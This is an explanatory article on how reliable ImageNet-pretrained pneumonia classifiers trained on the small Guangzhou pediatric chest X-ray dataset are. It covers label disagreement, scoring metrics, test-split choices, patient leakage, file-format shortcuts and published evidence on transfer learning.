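# How reliable is pneumonia detection from chest X-rays when an ImageNet-pretrained network is trained on a small dataset?

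## What are these classifiers, and how are they built?

Pneumonia classifiers are programs that judge from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia, an infection that inflames the lungs. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (Roy Choudhury, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that the disease kills more than 700,000 children a year. Many of these children live in places with few radiologists, which is the usual argument for automating the reading of their X-rays. To build a classifier, developers often take a neural network already trained on everyday photographs and retrain it on a few thousand chest X-rays. Papers on such networks commonly report accuracies well above 90%. To judge those figures, readers need to know what the labels on the X-rays record and how the developers trained and tested the network.

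### Pneumonia on a radiograph

Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray because air lets the rays through. Fluid and pus absorb more of them and look pale. Radiologists call a pale area an opacity, and they call it a consolidation when the air spaces in that part of the lung have filled up. *Visualization and Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Detecting Pneumonia* (Rajaraman, Candemir and colleagues, 2018) gives the textbook patterns: clear lungs in a healthy child, a consolidation confined to one lobe in bacterial pneumonia, and a diffuse pattern across both lungs in viral pneumonia. These patterns overlap a good deal in real cases, and a review of clinical practice, *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children* (Andronikou, Lambert and colleagues, 2017), concludes that radiographs cannot reliably separate viral from bacterial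 disease.

Readers disagree even on the simpler question of whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. A radiograph flattens the chest into two dimensions, so the ribs, vessels, heart and diaphragm overlap the lung tissue. Andronikou and colleagues note that normal soft tissue can hide up to 40% of the lung in a single frontal view. Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the disagreement. Some radiologists use "infiltrate" for filled air spaces and others for thickening of the tissue between them, and readers disagree about this finding more than any other.

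Several groups have measured the disagreement. For *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, a study from northern England, a consultant cardiothoracic radiologist re-read 169 radiographs of children with suspected pneumonia. The second reading differed from the original report in 22% of cases, and in 26% of cases among children under five. Researchers often express agreement as Cohen's kappa:

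κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The English readers agreed on 78% of the radiographs with a kappa of 0.70, which means they would have agreed on roughly 27% by chance.

Readers can disagree even when they follow the same rules. *The radiological diagnosis of pneumonia in children* describes how vaccine researchers struggled for years without a consistent definition of pneumonia on a radiograph before the WHO published a reading standard in 2001. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, two readers in Kilifi, Kenya, who applied the standard reached a kappa of 0.68 for radiologically confirmed pneumonia, but agreed much less on the looser category "other infiltrate".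 Agreement among trainees can be far lower. In *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children*, three paediatric residents who read 200 radiographs of wheezing children had an overall kappa of 0.2.

A label read from a radiograph also differs from a diagnosis. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from the whole patient, using the radiograph as one piece of evidence and sometimes doing without it. PERCH, a study of childhood pneumonia in seven African and Asian countries, enrolled patients based on clinical signs. Under the WHO definition given in *Chest Radiograph Findings in Childhood Pneumonia Cases From the Multisite PERCH Study*, a child with a cough or laboured breathing whose lower chest wall draws inward has severe pneumonia, whatever a radiograph shows.

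Radiographs and clinical evidence can disagree in either direction. Andronikou and colleagues cite a South African study in which 25% of the radiographs from children admitted with pneumonia showed no sign of it. They also cite reports of infiltrates in 5–19% of children with fever who had no rapid breathing, low oxygen or other sign of a chest infection. In *Clinical Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Pneumonia*, 83 of 377 emergency patients with fever and respiratory symptoms had pneumonia, but it was visible on the radiographs of only 59, so even a perfect reader of the radiographs would have missed the other 24.

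A network trained on radiograph labels learns to reproduce the judgement of whoever labelled the images, so the quality of those labels limits how reliable it can be. Its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the labellers. Where they consistently made the same mistake, a network that repeats it is counted as correct.

### Convolutional networks, ImageNet and transfer learning

A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network turns the grid into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images, each unit takes its input from a small patch, often three pixels by three. The network applies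 the same weights across the whole image to produce a map of where a particular small pattern occurs.

Later layers work on the maps from earlier ones. Williams, Hornung and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning and its Application for Healthcare Delivery*, describe the progression: corners, angled lines and gradients in the lower layers, then more complex features such as branch-like objects or cloudy regions. By the end the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its features. A last layer, the classifier, converts the list into a probability. For a yes-or-no question with features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the formula is

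p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

The training program sets the network's weights automatically. It runs labelled images through the network and computes a penalty, called the loss, for each answer. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate controls the size of these shifts, and one full pass through the training images is an epoch.

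ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that appears throughout this literature, has about 23 million weights. Five thousand radiographs are very few for fitting that many weights, and the network can simply memorise its training images. Developers therefore use transfer learning, which means starting from the weights of a network already trained on ImageNet instead of from random ones. ImageNet is a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and most developers use a portion of it that holds more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds and vehicles. Anyone can download networks already trained on it. Williams and colleagues reason that a large part of any image network only extracts features, and that those features are general enough to use for other pictures.

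The backbone is the pretrained part of the network that turns an image into features. Some developers freeze the backbone, leaving its ImageNet-trained weights unchanged, and train only a new classifier on top. Others fine-tune it, which means they continue training some or all of its weights on chest X-rays.

### The usual recipe

Papers follow nearly the same sequence of steps, though the details differ. Roy Choudhury follows it, as do Xin, Li and Yi (2021) in *Limited generalizability of deep learning algorithm for pediatric pneumonia classification*.

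1. Resize every radiograph, usually to 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet. A radiograph of 1,500 × 1,000 pixels keeps about 3% of its pixels.
2. Copy the grey image into three identical channels, because a network trained on colour photographs expects separate red, green and blue values. Then rescale the brightness values with ImageNet's averages, so that they fall in the range for which the pretrained weights work.
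3. Remove the last layer, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and attach a new one for pneumonia and normal.
4. Train on the labelled radiographs. Most developers also alter each training image slightly and at random every time it comes round, a practice called augmentation. Xin and colleagues rotated images by up to 20 degrees, cropped them and mirrored them. Roy Choudhury also shifted them, zoomed in or out and varied brightness and contrast.
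5. After each epoch, measure performance on a validation set, images kept out of training, and keep the weights from the best epoch. Xin and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and set aside a tenth of their training images for this purpose. Roy Choudhury allowed up to 50 epochs and stopped after ten without improvement.
6. Run the chosen network on a test set, images that played no part in training or in the choice of epoch, and report the result.

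Developers can vary these steps considerably. Xin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005. Roy Choudhury's fine-tuned networks used 0.001 for the new classifier (200 times as high) and 0.0001 for the part of the backbone that continued to train (20 times as high). Other teams combine networks. Mabrouk, Díaz Redondo and colleagues (2023), in *Pneumonia Detection on chest X-ray images*, fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks, combined their features and reported an accuracy of 93.91%.

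### How to score a classifier

The network's output is a number between 0 and 1. To get a yes or no, the developer chooses a threshold and counts every image above it as flagged. Suppose a test set holds 300 radiographs with pneumonia and 100 without, and a classifier produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged as pneumonia | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| No pneumonia | 30 | 70 | 100 |

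Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right, (285 + 70) / 400 or 88.8%. Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia cases that it flags, 285 / 300 or 95%. Specificity is the share of cases without pneumonia that it clears, 70 / 100 or 70%. Accuracy is fairly high even though the classifier raises a false alarm for three in ten patients without pneumonia, because those patients make up only a quarter of the test set. A program that always answered "pneumonia" would have an accuracy of 75%.

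Balanced accuracy guards against this. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 82.5%, and the program that always answers "pneumonia" gets 50%.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the classifier ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia. The invented test set contains 300 × 100 = 30,000 such pairs, so if the pneumonia case has the higher score in 27,600 of them, the AUC is 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

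A high AUC does not guarantee a good threshold. In *Integrating Local and Global Representation Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, EfficientNetV2-S and Swin-T had almost the same AUC, 0.9955 and 0.9964. Across 4,273 pneumonia and 1,583 normal images, EfficientNetV2-S missed 104 pneumonia images and raised 63 false alarms, while Swin-T missed 251 and raised 37.

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients actually have the disease. If it gives 50 patients a probability of about 0.8, about 40 of them should have pneumonia. If only 30 do, the classifier overstates the risk, and a doctor who takes its output at face value will treat too many people. AUC does not detect this error because it depends only on how the scores rank patients, and halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a review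 that tabulates recent diagnostic models, marks calibration as "not reported" for some of them.

All of these measures depend on which images the developer tests. An internal test uses new images from the same source as the training images, typically the same hospital, with the same machines and the same people assigning labels. An external test uses images from a source that supplied no training images. Xin and colleagues trained a network on children's radiographs from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, then tested it internally on 624 more from that hospital and externally on 383 from the US National Institutes of Health, all of children in the same age range. Most papers report only an internal test, and most of those tests use the same Guangzhou images.

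### The Guangzhou dataset

The Guangzhou dataset contains 5,856 frontal chest radiographs of children aged 1 to 5 from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center. Daniel Kermany and colleagues released it in 2018 with a paper in the journal *Cell*, "Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning". The hospital took the radiographs during routine care, and the researchers selected them afterwards.

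The dataset's curators first removed every unreadable or low-quality scan. Two physicians then labelled the rest, and a third checked the labels of the test images (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*). Xin and colleagues point out that the curators never stated the physicians' specialty. Yao and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the labels drew on clinical information, such as symptoms or laboratory results. The safest assumption is that a "pneumonia" label means physicians judged the radiograph to show pneumonia.

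PERCH labelled its 4,172 images more carefully. According to *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, two readers drawn at random from a panel of 14 interpreted each image, and any disagreement went to two arbitrators who did not know the earlier verdicts. The readers first had to pass a test on reference images, but the pass mark was modest. According to *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, they had to reach the correct conclusion on at least half of all images, and on 66% of those with consolidation.

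The Guangzhou dataset has 2,780 images labeled as bacterial pneumonia and 1,493 labeled as viral, but most studies merge the two and train the network to distinguish pneumonia from normal. The dataset has no class for children with other chest diseases, which makes the task easier than diagnosis in a hospital.

The authors divided the images into 5,232 for training and 624 for testing. The 624 are the official test split, and the rest are the training pool. Many researchers, however, download a copy from the data-science website Kaggle, which has three folders with 5,216 training, 16 validation and 624 test images. Subtraction shows where the 16 came from:

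| | Pneumonia | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 3,883 | 1,349 | 5,232 |
| Kaggle training folder | 3,875 | 1,341 | 5,216 |
| Difference | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Test set, both versions | 390 | 234 | 624 |

The difference matches the eight pneumonia and eight normal images that Roy Choudhury found in the Kaggle validation folder. Whoever prepared the copy moved 16 images out of the training set and left the test set's size and class counts unchanged. With only 16 validation images, classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. Some descriptions, including UCF's *Chest X-Ray Images (Pneumonia)*, give a total of 5,863 images, but the three folders they list add up to 5,856.

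Pneumonia makes up 74% of the training pool and 62.5% of the official test split. A program that answered "pneumonia" for every image would reach those accuracies, so any reported score should be compared with the figure for the set it was measured on.

It is less certain that the split is patient-disjoint, meaning that no child has images in both the training and test sets. The release notes for the current version, Kermany (2018), *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, describe the training and test sets as "of independent patients". But the download also contains eye scans, and the notes for the previous version, *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*, described only the eye scans that way, so the description may not apply to the X-rays. This matters because the file-naming scheme in the notes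 numbers each patient's images, which suggests that some patients have several.

Kermany and colleagues also set the first benchmark. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, they used InceptionV3, pretrained on ImageNet, with a frozen backbone. Roy Choudhury calls it a custom network, which conflicts with that description. The network separated pneumonia from normal with an accuracy of 92.8%, a sensitivity of 93.2%, a specificity of 90.1% and an AUC of 0.968. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because on 390 pneumonia and 234 normal images, that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 92.0%, a difference of about five images. Balanced accuracy was 91.7%, far above the 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The test was internal.

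## Why does the same dataset give 99% in one study and 86% in another?

Kermany and colleagues reported an accuracy of 92.8% on the official test split in 2018. Later teams have used the same 5,856 radiographs and reported accuracies from about 84% to more than 99%. Part of that spread comes from how each team chose its test images. For example, two recent studies had one network in common, which they trained on much the same images but tested on different ones.

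### Two ways to choose the test images

Roy Choudhury tested on images taken from Kaggle's training folder instead of the official test split. The study randomly divided the folder's 5,216 images into 4,172 for training, 521 for validation and 523 for testing. A new split was reasonable because the official validation set has only 16 images, too few for deciding when to stop training. The study used a standard function from the scikit-learn software library, which kept the share of pneumonia the same in all three parts but did not account for which child each image came from. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 then classified 520 of the 523 test images correctly, or 99.43%. It missed two of the 388 pneumonia cases and misclassified one of the 135 normal X-rays as pneumonia.

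Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, kept the official test split except for six exact duplicates, which left 618 test images. They needed a larger validation set, so they took one from Kaggle's training folder. They grouped the images by the patient or study number in the filename, so that no group had images in both the training and validation sets. After they removed 26 duplicates from the folder, they had 4,420 training images and 770 validation images.

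They compared nine networks on these images: a small convolutional network trained from scratch and eight networks pretrained on ImageNet. All nine had the same data split, augmentation and training budget. They trained each network with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and averaged the results. In the main comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights of the pretrained networks and chose each decision threshold on the validation set.

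The network with the highest AUC, 0.974, was ViT-B/16. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates the patches to one another instead of applying small filters across the picture. Its accuracy was only 0.858 and its balanced accuracy 0.811. ResNet-50 allows a closer comparison, because both studies fine-tuned it:

| Study and network | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
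|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Choudhury, ResNet-50 | 523 cut at random from the training pool | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Vangala and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 618 from the official test split | 98.4% | 67.1% | 82.8% | about 87% |
| Vangala and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 618 from the official test split | 99.6% | 62.6% | 81.1% | 85.8% |

(The 87% follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of pneumonia in the official test split.)

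Sensitivity barely differs between the studies, and nearly the whole gap is in specificity. Roy Choudhury's network misclassified one normal radiograph in 135 as pneumonia, while the ResNet-50 that Vangala and colleagues trained misclassified about one in three. ViT-B/16 missed only one or two cases of pneumonia in the official test split but misclassified more than 80 normal radiographs.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 98.3% to 99.8% for the 99.4% result on 523 test images, and about 83% to 88% for the 85.8% result on 618 images.

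The mix of cases explains a little more of the difference. Pneumonia makes up 74% of Roy Choudhury's test set and 62.5% of the official test split, and a network that diagnoses pneumonia too often has higher accuracy where pneumonia is more common. With the same sensitivity and specificity, Vangala and colleagues' ResNet-50 would reach about 90% accuracy on a test set with Roy Choudhury's mix. But balanced accuracy, which does not depend on the mix, still differs by more than 16 points between the two studies.

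The teams also trained their networks differently. For example, Roy Choudhury fine-tuned only the last two blocks of the backbone, while Vangala and colleagues fine-tuned all of it. This difference probably matters less than the choice of test images, since none of Vangala and colleagues' networks, frozen or fine-tuned, had a balanced accuracy above 0.835 on the official test split.

The AUCs in Vangala and colleagues' table range from 0.893 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.974 for ViT-B/16, a spread of 0.081, but they state that the eight pretrained networks differ by only 0.026. They use the smaller figure to argue that the choice of network matters less than choices about training and evaluation. Their table does not support that comparison, because the 0.081 spread is nearly twice the average change of 0.044 that they found between frozen and fine-tuned backbones. Leaving out the two weakest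 networks would reduce the spread to 0.028, but they describe 0.026 as the range across all eight. Their tests of the official test split do not rely on this figure.

### How the official test images differ from the rest

If Kermany and colleagues had drawn the 624 test images at random, no program could distinguish them from the rest. To check whether one could, Vangala and colleagues ran the images through a ResNet-50 with a frozen backbone and saved each image's features. They then trained a logistic regression, which uses the same formula as the last layer of a pneumonia classifier, to separate the official test images from those in the training pool.

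To test it fairly, they used five-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the images into five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. They ran the same test in several versions:

| What the classifier had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Training pool and official test split, all images | 0.697 |
| The same, normal radiographs only | 0.898 |
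| The same, pneumonia radiographs only | 0.664 |
| The same, with the pool and test labels shuffled | 0.503 |
| The authors' own training and validation sets | 0.542 |

The last two rows are controls, and their results were close to guessing, as they should be, so the method does not find differences in every comparison. The results for each class are more informative than the overall result because the official test split has a larger share of normal radiographs. A classifier could exploit that when it sorts all the images together, but not when every image is normal.

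The authors also express the difference as a distance,

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

where ε is the classifier's error rate, averaged over the two groups. Guessing gives an ε of 0.5 and a distance of 0, and perfect sorting gives a distance of 2. For normal radiographs the distance was 1.226, which corresponds to an error rate of about 19%. A simple classifier could therefore assign a normal radiograph to the right group about four times in five. The distance was 0.395 for pneumonia radiographs and 0.117 between the authors' own training and validation sets.

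The difference is largest for normal radiographs, which are also the images that the pneumonia networks misclassify. A plausible explanation is that a network learns what "normal" looks like from the training pool, then classifies many normal radiographs as pneumonia because they look different from those in the pool. Nobody can check where the difference came from, because the released data do not record how the hospital took the images or how the curators processed them.

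Vangala and colleagues next tried to predict the diagnosis without looking at the pictures. They used only properties of the image file: width and height, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode, and the JPEG tables that set how coarsely the software compressed the image. On these they trained gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.992. When they trained it on the pool and tested it on the official test split, its balanced accuracy was 0.496, no better than guessing.

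The normal and pneumonia radiographs in the training pool differ systematically in how their files were stored or processed, which has nothing to do with the lungs. A random split of the pool gives training and test sets with the same difference, so a network could score well partly by picking up traces of file handling. This does not help on the official test split, because the link between file properties and diagnosis does not carry over to it.

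The paper notes that its experiment does not prove that any particular network uses this shortcut. A pneumonia network receives only the resized grid of brightness values, not the file size or the compression tables. Traces of the original file could still survive in that grid, because squeezing a wide image into a square narrows the chest, and heavy JPEG compression leaves faint block patterns. Experiments in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) make the idea more plausible. A ResNet-50 trained on images whose JPEG settings were correlated with the labels became more sensitive to such settings, and stronger correlations increased this sensitivity. The study did not test pneumonia networks, so the shortcut remains a suspicion for the Guangzhou dataset.

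The networks must also have learned more than the shortcut. A network that relied on the shortcut alone would do no better than guessing on the official test split, as the file predictor did, but all eight pretrained networks ranked those images well, with AUCs of at least 0.893. Much of what they learned from the training pool evidently applies to the official test images too. The decision threshold transfers less well, which is why ViT-B/16 can have an AUC of 0.974 and still produce so many false alarms.

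### Patient leakage and duplicates

A random split can also cause patient leakage, where images of the same patient end up in both the training and the test set. Two radiographs of one child share the shape of the ribs and heart, and if the hospital took them during the same illness, they will usually have the same label. A network that has memorised the training image can then classify the test image correctly without having learned much about pneumonia.

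Roy Choudhury's split allowed this because the splitting function did not keep each child's images together. The study doesn't report how many children were affected, but we can estimate a rough minimum. In *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026) counted 3,257 patients for the 5,856 images, which leaves 2,599 images beyond the first one of each child. Even if all 640 images outside Kaggle's training folder were among these extras, 1,959 would remain inside it, so at least 38% of the folder's images belong to a child who appears there more than once. Since 80% of the folder was used for training, each such image in the test set had at least an 80% chance of belonging to a child who was also in the training set. If the patient count is right, about 30% or more of the test images probably did.

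Sources disagree on whether the official test split also leaks. Kermany's release notes describe the training and test patients as independent, but this may apply only to the eye scans in the same download. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* used PneumoniaMNIST, a repackaged copy of the dataset with the same number of test images, and describes it as keeping all of a child's images in one part. But Ouerhani and colleagues found patient numbers that appear in both the training and test folders, as did Shahi and Bagale (2025) in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*. Neither team reports how many there are or shows that a shared number belongs to the same child; the curators may have restarted the numbering in each folder. Either way, leakage raises scores, so it cannot explain why networks do worse on the official test split.

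Duplicate images are an extreme form of the same problem, and Vangala and colleagues searched for near-copies as well as exact ones. They shrank each image to a grey grid of 64 × 64 pixels, subtracted its average brightness, and compared grids using the correlation

ρ(x, y) = (x̃ · ỹ) / (‖x̃‖ ‖ỹ‖)

where x̃ and ỹ are the two grids after the subtraction. Identical images have a correlation of 1. No official test image had a match of 0.98 or higher in the training pool. At a looser cutoff of 0.95, the method flagged 14 of the 624 for inspection by eye.

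A cruder and more common method, also tested in the study, reduces each image to 64 bits that record where brightness rises or falls. It flagged about 93% of the official test split as duplicates, because frontal chest radiographs all have much the same layout. Relying on it would have led to a false finding of massive leakage. The finer comparison detects copies of an image but can miss repeat visits by the same child, because two radiographs taken a week apart may differ enough in posture and exposure to fall below 0.98.

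No published study appears to have measured directly how much patient leakage raises scores on the Guangzhou radiographs. The closest evidence comes from the eye scans that Kermany and colleagues released alongside them. These are slices from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in layers, and neighbouring slices look almost identical. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, found a 92% overlap between the training and test sets in version 2 of the eye-scan collection and none in version 3. They trained the same small network on different splits of each version:

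| Split of the eye scans | Accuracy, version 2 | Accuracy, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 91.1% | 70.4% |
| Random, image by image | 77.0% | 73.8% |
| Random, with each patient or scan kept together | 66.9% | 67.1% |

Splitting the data image by image gave accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than keeping all images from the same patient or scan together. The released split of version 2 inflated accuracy even more, because identical images appeared in both the training and test sets. The difference was only about 4 points for telling cancerous from healthy breast tissue (97.8% against 93.5%), but about 30 points on another set of eye scans. Tampu and colleagues suggest that leakage raises accuracy less when the task is easy.

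Having the same patients in the training and test sets should affect the radiographs less than image collections with many slices per patient. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public set of 3,064 brain-scan slices from 233 patients, or 13.2 per patient. In one popular collection that reuses these slices, 192 of the 201 test images that could be traced to the original set had another slice from the same patient in the training set. The Guangzhou dataset has 1.8 images per child, so it offers far fewer such matches. Even in brain scans, the effect on scores can be hard to determine. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), balanced accuracy was higher when the data were split by image than by patient, but a follow-up experiment with a fixed test set did not establish why.

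### Scores from other splits

Networks can score high on the Guangzhou dataset without patient leakage. Shahi and Bagale merged the training pool with the official test split, then re-split the images by patient into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Their seven pretrained networks reached accuracies of 96–98%. Ouerhani and colleagues also merged and re-split the images by patient. They combined features from two pretrained networks, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, and reached 97.59% accuracy on 541 test images, with a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 96.1%.

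ResNet-50's results on three different splits give a rough idea of how much the split matters. Its balanced accuracy was 99.4% on Roy Choudhury's random split, about 95.5% on Shahi and Bagale's split by patient, and 82.8% on the official test split. Leakage might explain some of the first drop of 4 points, although the two teams also trained their networks differently. The second drop, of about 13 points, is between a test set drawn from the same mixture of images as the training set and one drawn from a different mixture. Splitting by patient prevents a network from recognising a child it saw in training, but the file differences between normal and pneumonia images remain in both the training and test sets.

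Some studies have scored well above 86% on the official test split, however. Ouerhani and colleagues list seven earlier studies that tested combinations of several networks on it. Their accuracies ranged from 84.12% to 96.39%, and six of the seven reached at least 91.67%. (One study used 640 test images because it added the 16 validation images.) The lowest score, by Bhatt and Shah, fits the pattern Vangala and colleagues found. Sensitivity was 99.23%, and precision, the share of flagged images that really had pneumonia, was 80.04%. Together, these figures imply about 96 false alarms among the 234 normal radiographs.

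Ouerhani and colleagues also report 97.59% for their own method on the official test split, with every pneumonia case detected. It is unclear whether they retrained the model for this test. If they reused the one from their own split, it had already trained on most of the official test images. Better methods may partly explain the other high scores. Some teams may also have used the test score to decide when to stop training or where to set the classification threshold, because the supplied validation set is so small.

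Papers often leave unclear how the data was split. *Lightweight Weighted Average Ensemble Model for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.63% accuracy with 90% of the images used for training and 10% for testing. It describes an earlier study by Chouhan and colleagues as using a 90/10 split too, while Ouerhani and colleagues list that study with 624 test images, the size of the official test split. Both can be right, because 624 images are 10.7% of the dataset. "90/10" alone therefore doesn't show whether a score comes from the official test split or a random one, and the ResNet-50 evidence suggests that scores on the two can differ by more than ten points.

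Different test splits make comparisons between papers less reliable. Roy Choudhury compares the 99.43% with the 92.8% of Kermany and colleagues and attributes the improvement to better validation and transfer learning. But Kermany and colleagues also used transfer learning, and they tested on the official test split. Roy Choudhury also reports that a 2019 study by Stephen and colleagues reached 95.3% with a combination of networks. Vangala and colleagues describe the same study as using a single network trained from scratch, with 93.7% accuracy on yet another split.

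## Does starting from ImageNet help when radiographs are few?

Almost all the networks in the studies above started from ImageNet weights, and Roy Choudhury attributes the 99.43% partly to transfer learning. Researchers can measure its contribution by training the same network once from ImageNet weights and once from random ones. ImageNet weights usually help a large network when there are a few thousand training images, but they add little when there are 200,000. By 2025 developers could also start from a backbone pretrained on radiographs, which often does better than either. Most of these comparisons use internal tests, and a higher internal score does not guarantee a better result at another hospital.

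### What carries over from photographs

Photographs of dogs and vehicles look very different from radiographs, but both contain edges and textures. The first layer of a network trained on ImageNet has many small striped filters, called Gabor filters, that each respond to edges at a particular angle. These filters also respond to the borders of the ribs and heart, so a pretrained network does not need to learn such filters from radiographs.

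ImageNet pretraining also brings each layer's weights to a workable scale. If weights are too large or too small, the signal grows or fades as it passes through dozens of layers, and training slows down.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tested these two explanations separately. To isolate the effect of scale, they replaced every pretrained weight in a layer with a random draw from the normal distribution

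w ~ N(μ, σ²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that layer's pretrained weights. This destroys the filters but keeps the scale. ResNet-50 learned faster from these weights than from ordinary random ones, on both photographs of the retina and chest radiographs. After training on 10,000 retinal images, its AUC was 0.933 from ordinary random weights, 0.944 from the rescaled random weights and 0.948 from ImageNet. Scale alone therefore supplied about three quarters of the gain.

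To find out which filters mattered, they copied pretrained weights into only the lowest layers, initialized the rest randomly, and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 0.91 on the retinal images. Copying the first layer saved more steps than also copying any later group of layers. Gabor filters computed from a formula worked as well as the pretrained first layer.

They also compared what each layer computed before and after training on medical images. Only the lowest layers still clearly resembled their ImageNet starting point. This is weak evidence that the network needed the ImageNet filters, because the first layer of ResNet-50 also stayed close to its starting point when it began with random weights. A network with far more weights than the task requires can fit the new images without changing its early layers much.

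### Large collections and the first small-data test

The main experiments by Raghu and colleagues gave little support for starting from ImageNet weights, which developers of medical networks did almost by default in 2019. Both experiments tested networks on images from the same source as the training images. On about 250,000 retinal images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC for diabetic eye disease from 0.964 to 0.967. On about 223,000 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest radiographs, it changed ResNet-50's AUC for five findings by between −0.011 and +0.006, which is within the variation between training runs. The largest drop was for consolidation, the finding closest to pneumonia.

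The researchers then cut the retinal training set to 5,000 images, about the size of the Guangzhou training pool. They compared ResNet-50 with two simple networks, each with four or five convolutional layers and about a third of its size:

| Network | Weights | AUC from random weights | AUC from ImageNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.024 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.003 |
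| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.001 |

ResNet-50's gain shrank as the training set grew, to 0.015 with 10,000 images and 0.004 with 50,000.

Raghu and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the size of the network. The small networks gained almost nothing from pretraining, though they should have benefited too if ImageNet features were valuable in themselves. Trained from random weights, the small networks also beat ResNet-50. In *Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, a summary for general readers, Raghu and Zhang (2019) suggest that large networks designed for ImageNet may have too many weights for a few thousand images. On this view, pretraining mostly compensates for the developer's choice of a large network.

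The explanation fits the figures, but it does not make pretraining pointless, because the pretrained ResNet-50 still had the highest AUC, 0.007 above the best small network. The comparison also covers only one large network and two small ones, and does not measure how much the results varied between runs. It used eye photographs, not chest radiographs. Diabetic eye disease shows up as tiny red dots in a colour photograph, while pneumonia appears as pale, often blurred areas in a grey image, so the gain from pretraining could be larger or smaller for chest radiographs.

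Two years later, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite overall conclusion in *CheXtransfer*. They trained 16 standard networks on CheXpert, which has 224,316 radiographs from 65,240 patients, and tested them internally on six labels, including consolidation. Starting from ImageNet raised the AUC by about 0.015 on average, a statistically significant gain. The smallest network, MobileNetV2, gained 0.040, while the much larger InceptionV4 lost 0.002.

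Both papers found no gain from ImageNet pretraining for ResNet-50 or Inception-v3, the only standard networks that Raghu and colleagues tested. Ke and colleagues also tested 14 other networks and found a gain for 12 of them.

The papers seem to disagree about how network size affects the gain from pretraining. Small networks gained least in the retinal experiment and most on CheXpert, where the rank correlation between the number of weights and the gain was −0.72. This may be because the small networks in the two papers are very different. Those of Raghu and colleagues have only a few layers, whereas MobileNetV2 has few weights spread over many layers, so badly scaled starting weights could harm it more. Training time may also matter. Ke and colleagues trained for only three epochs, which favours pretrained networks because they learn quickly. Raghu and colleagues trained for much longer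 on the chest radiographs, lowering the learning rate at epochs 30, 60 and 90. Neither paper tests these explanations.

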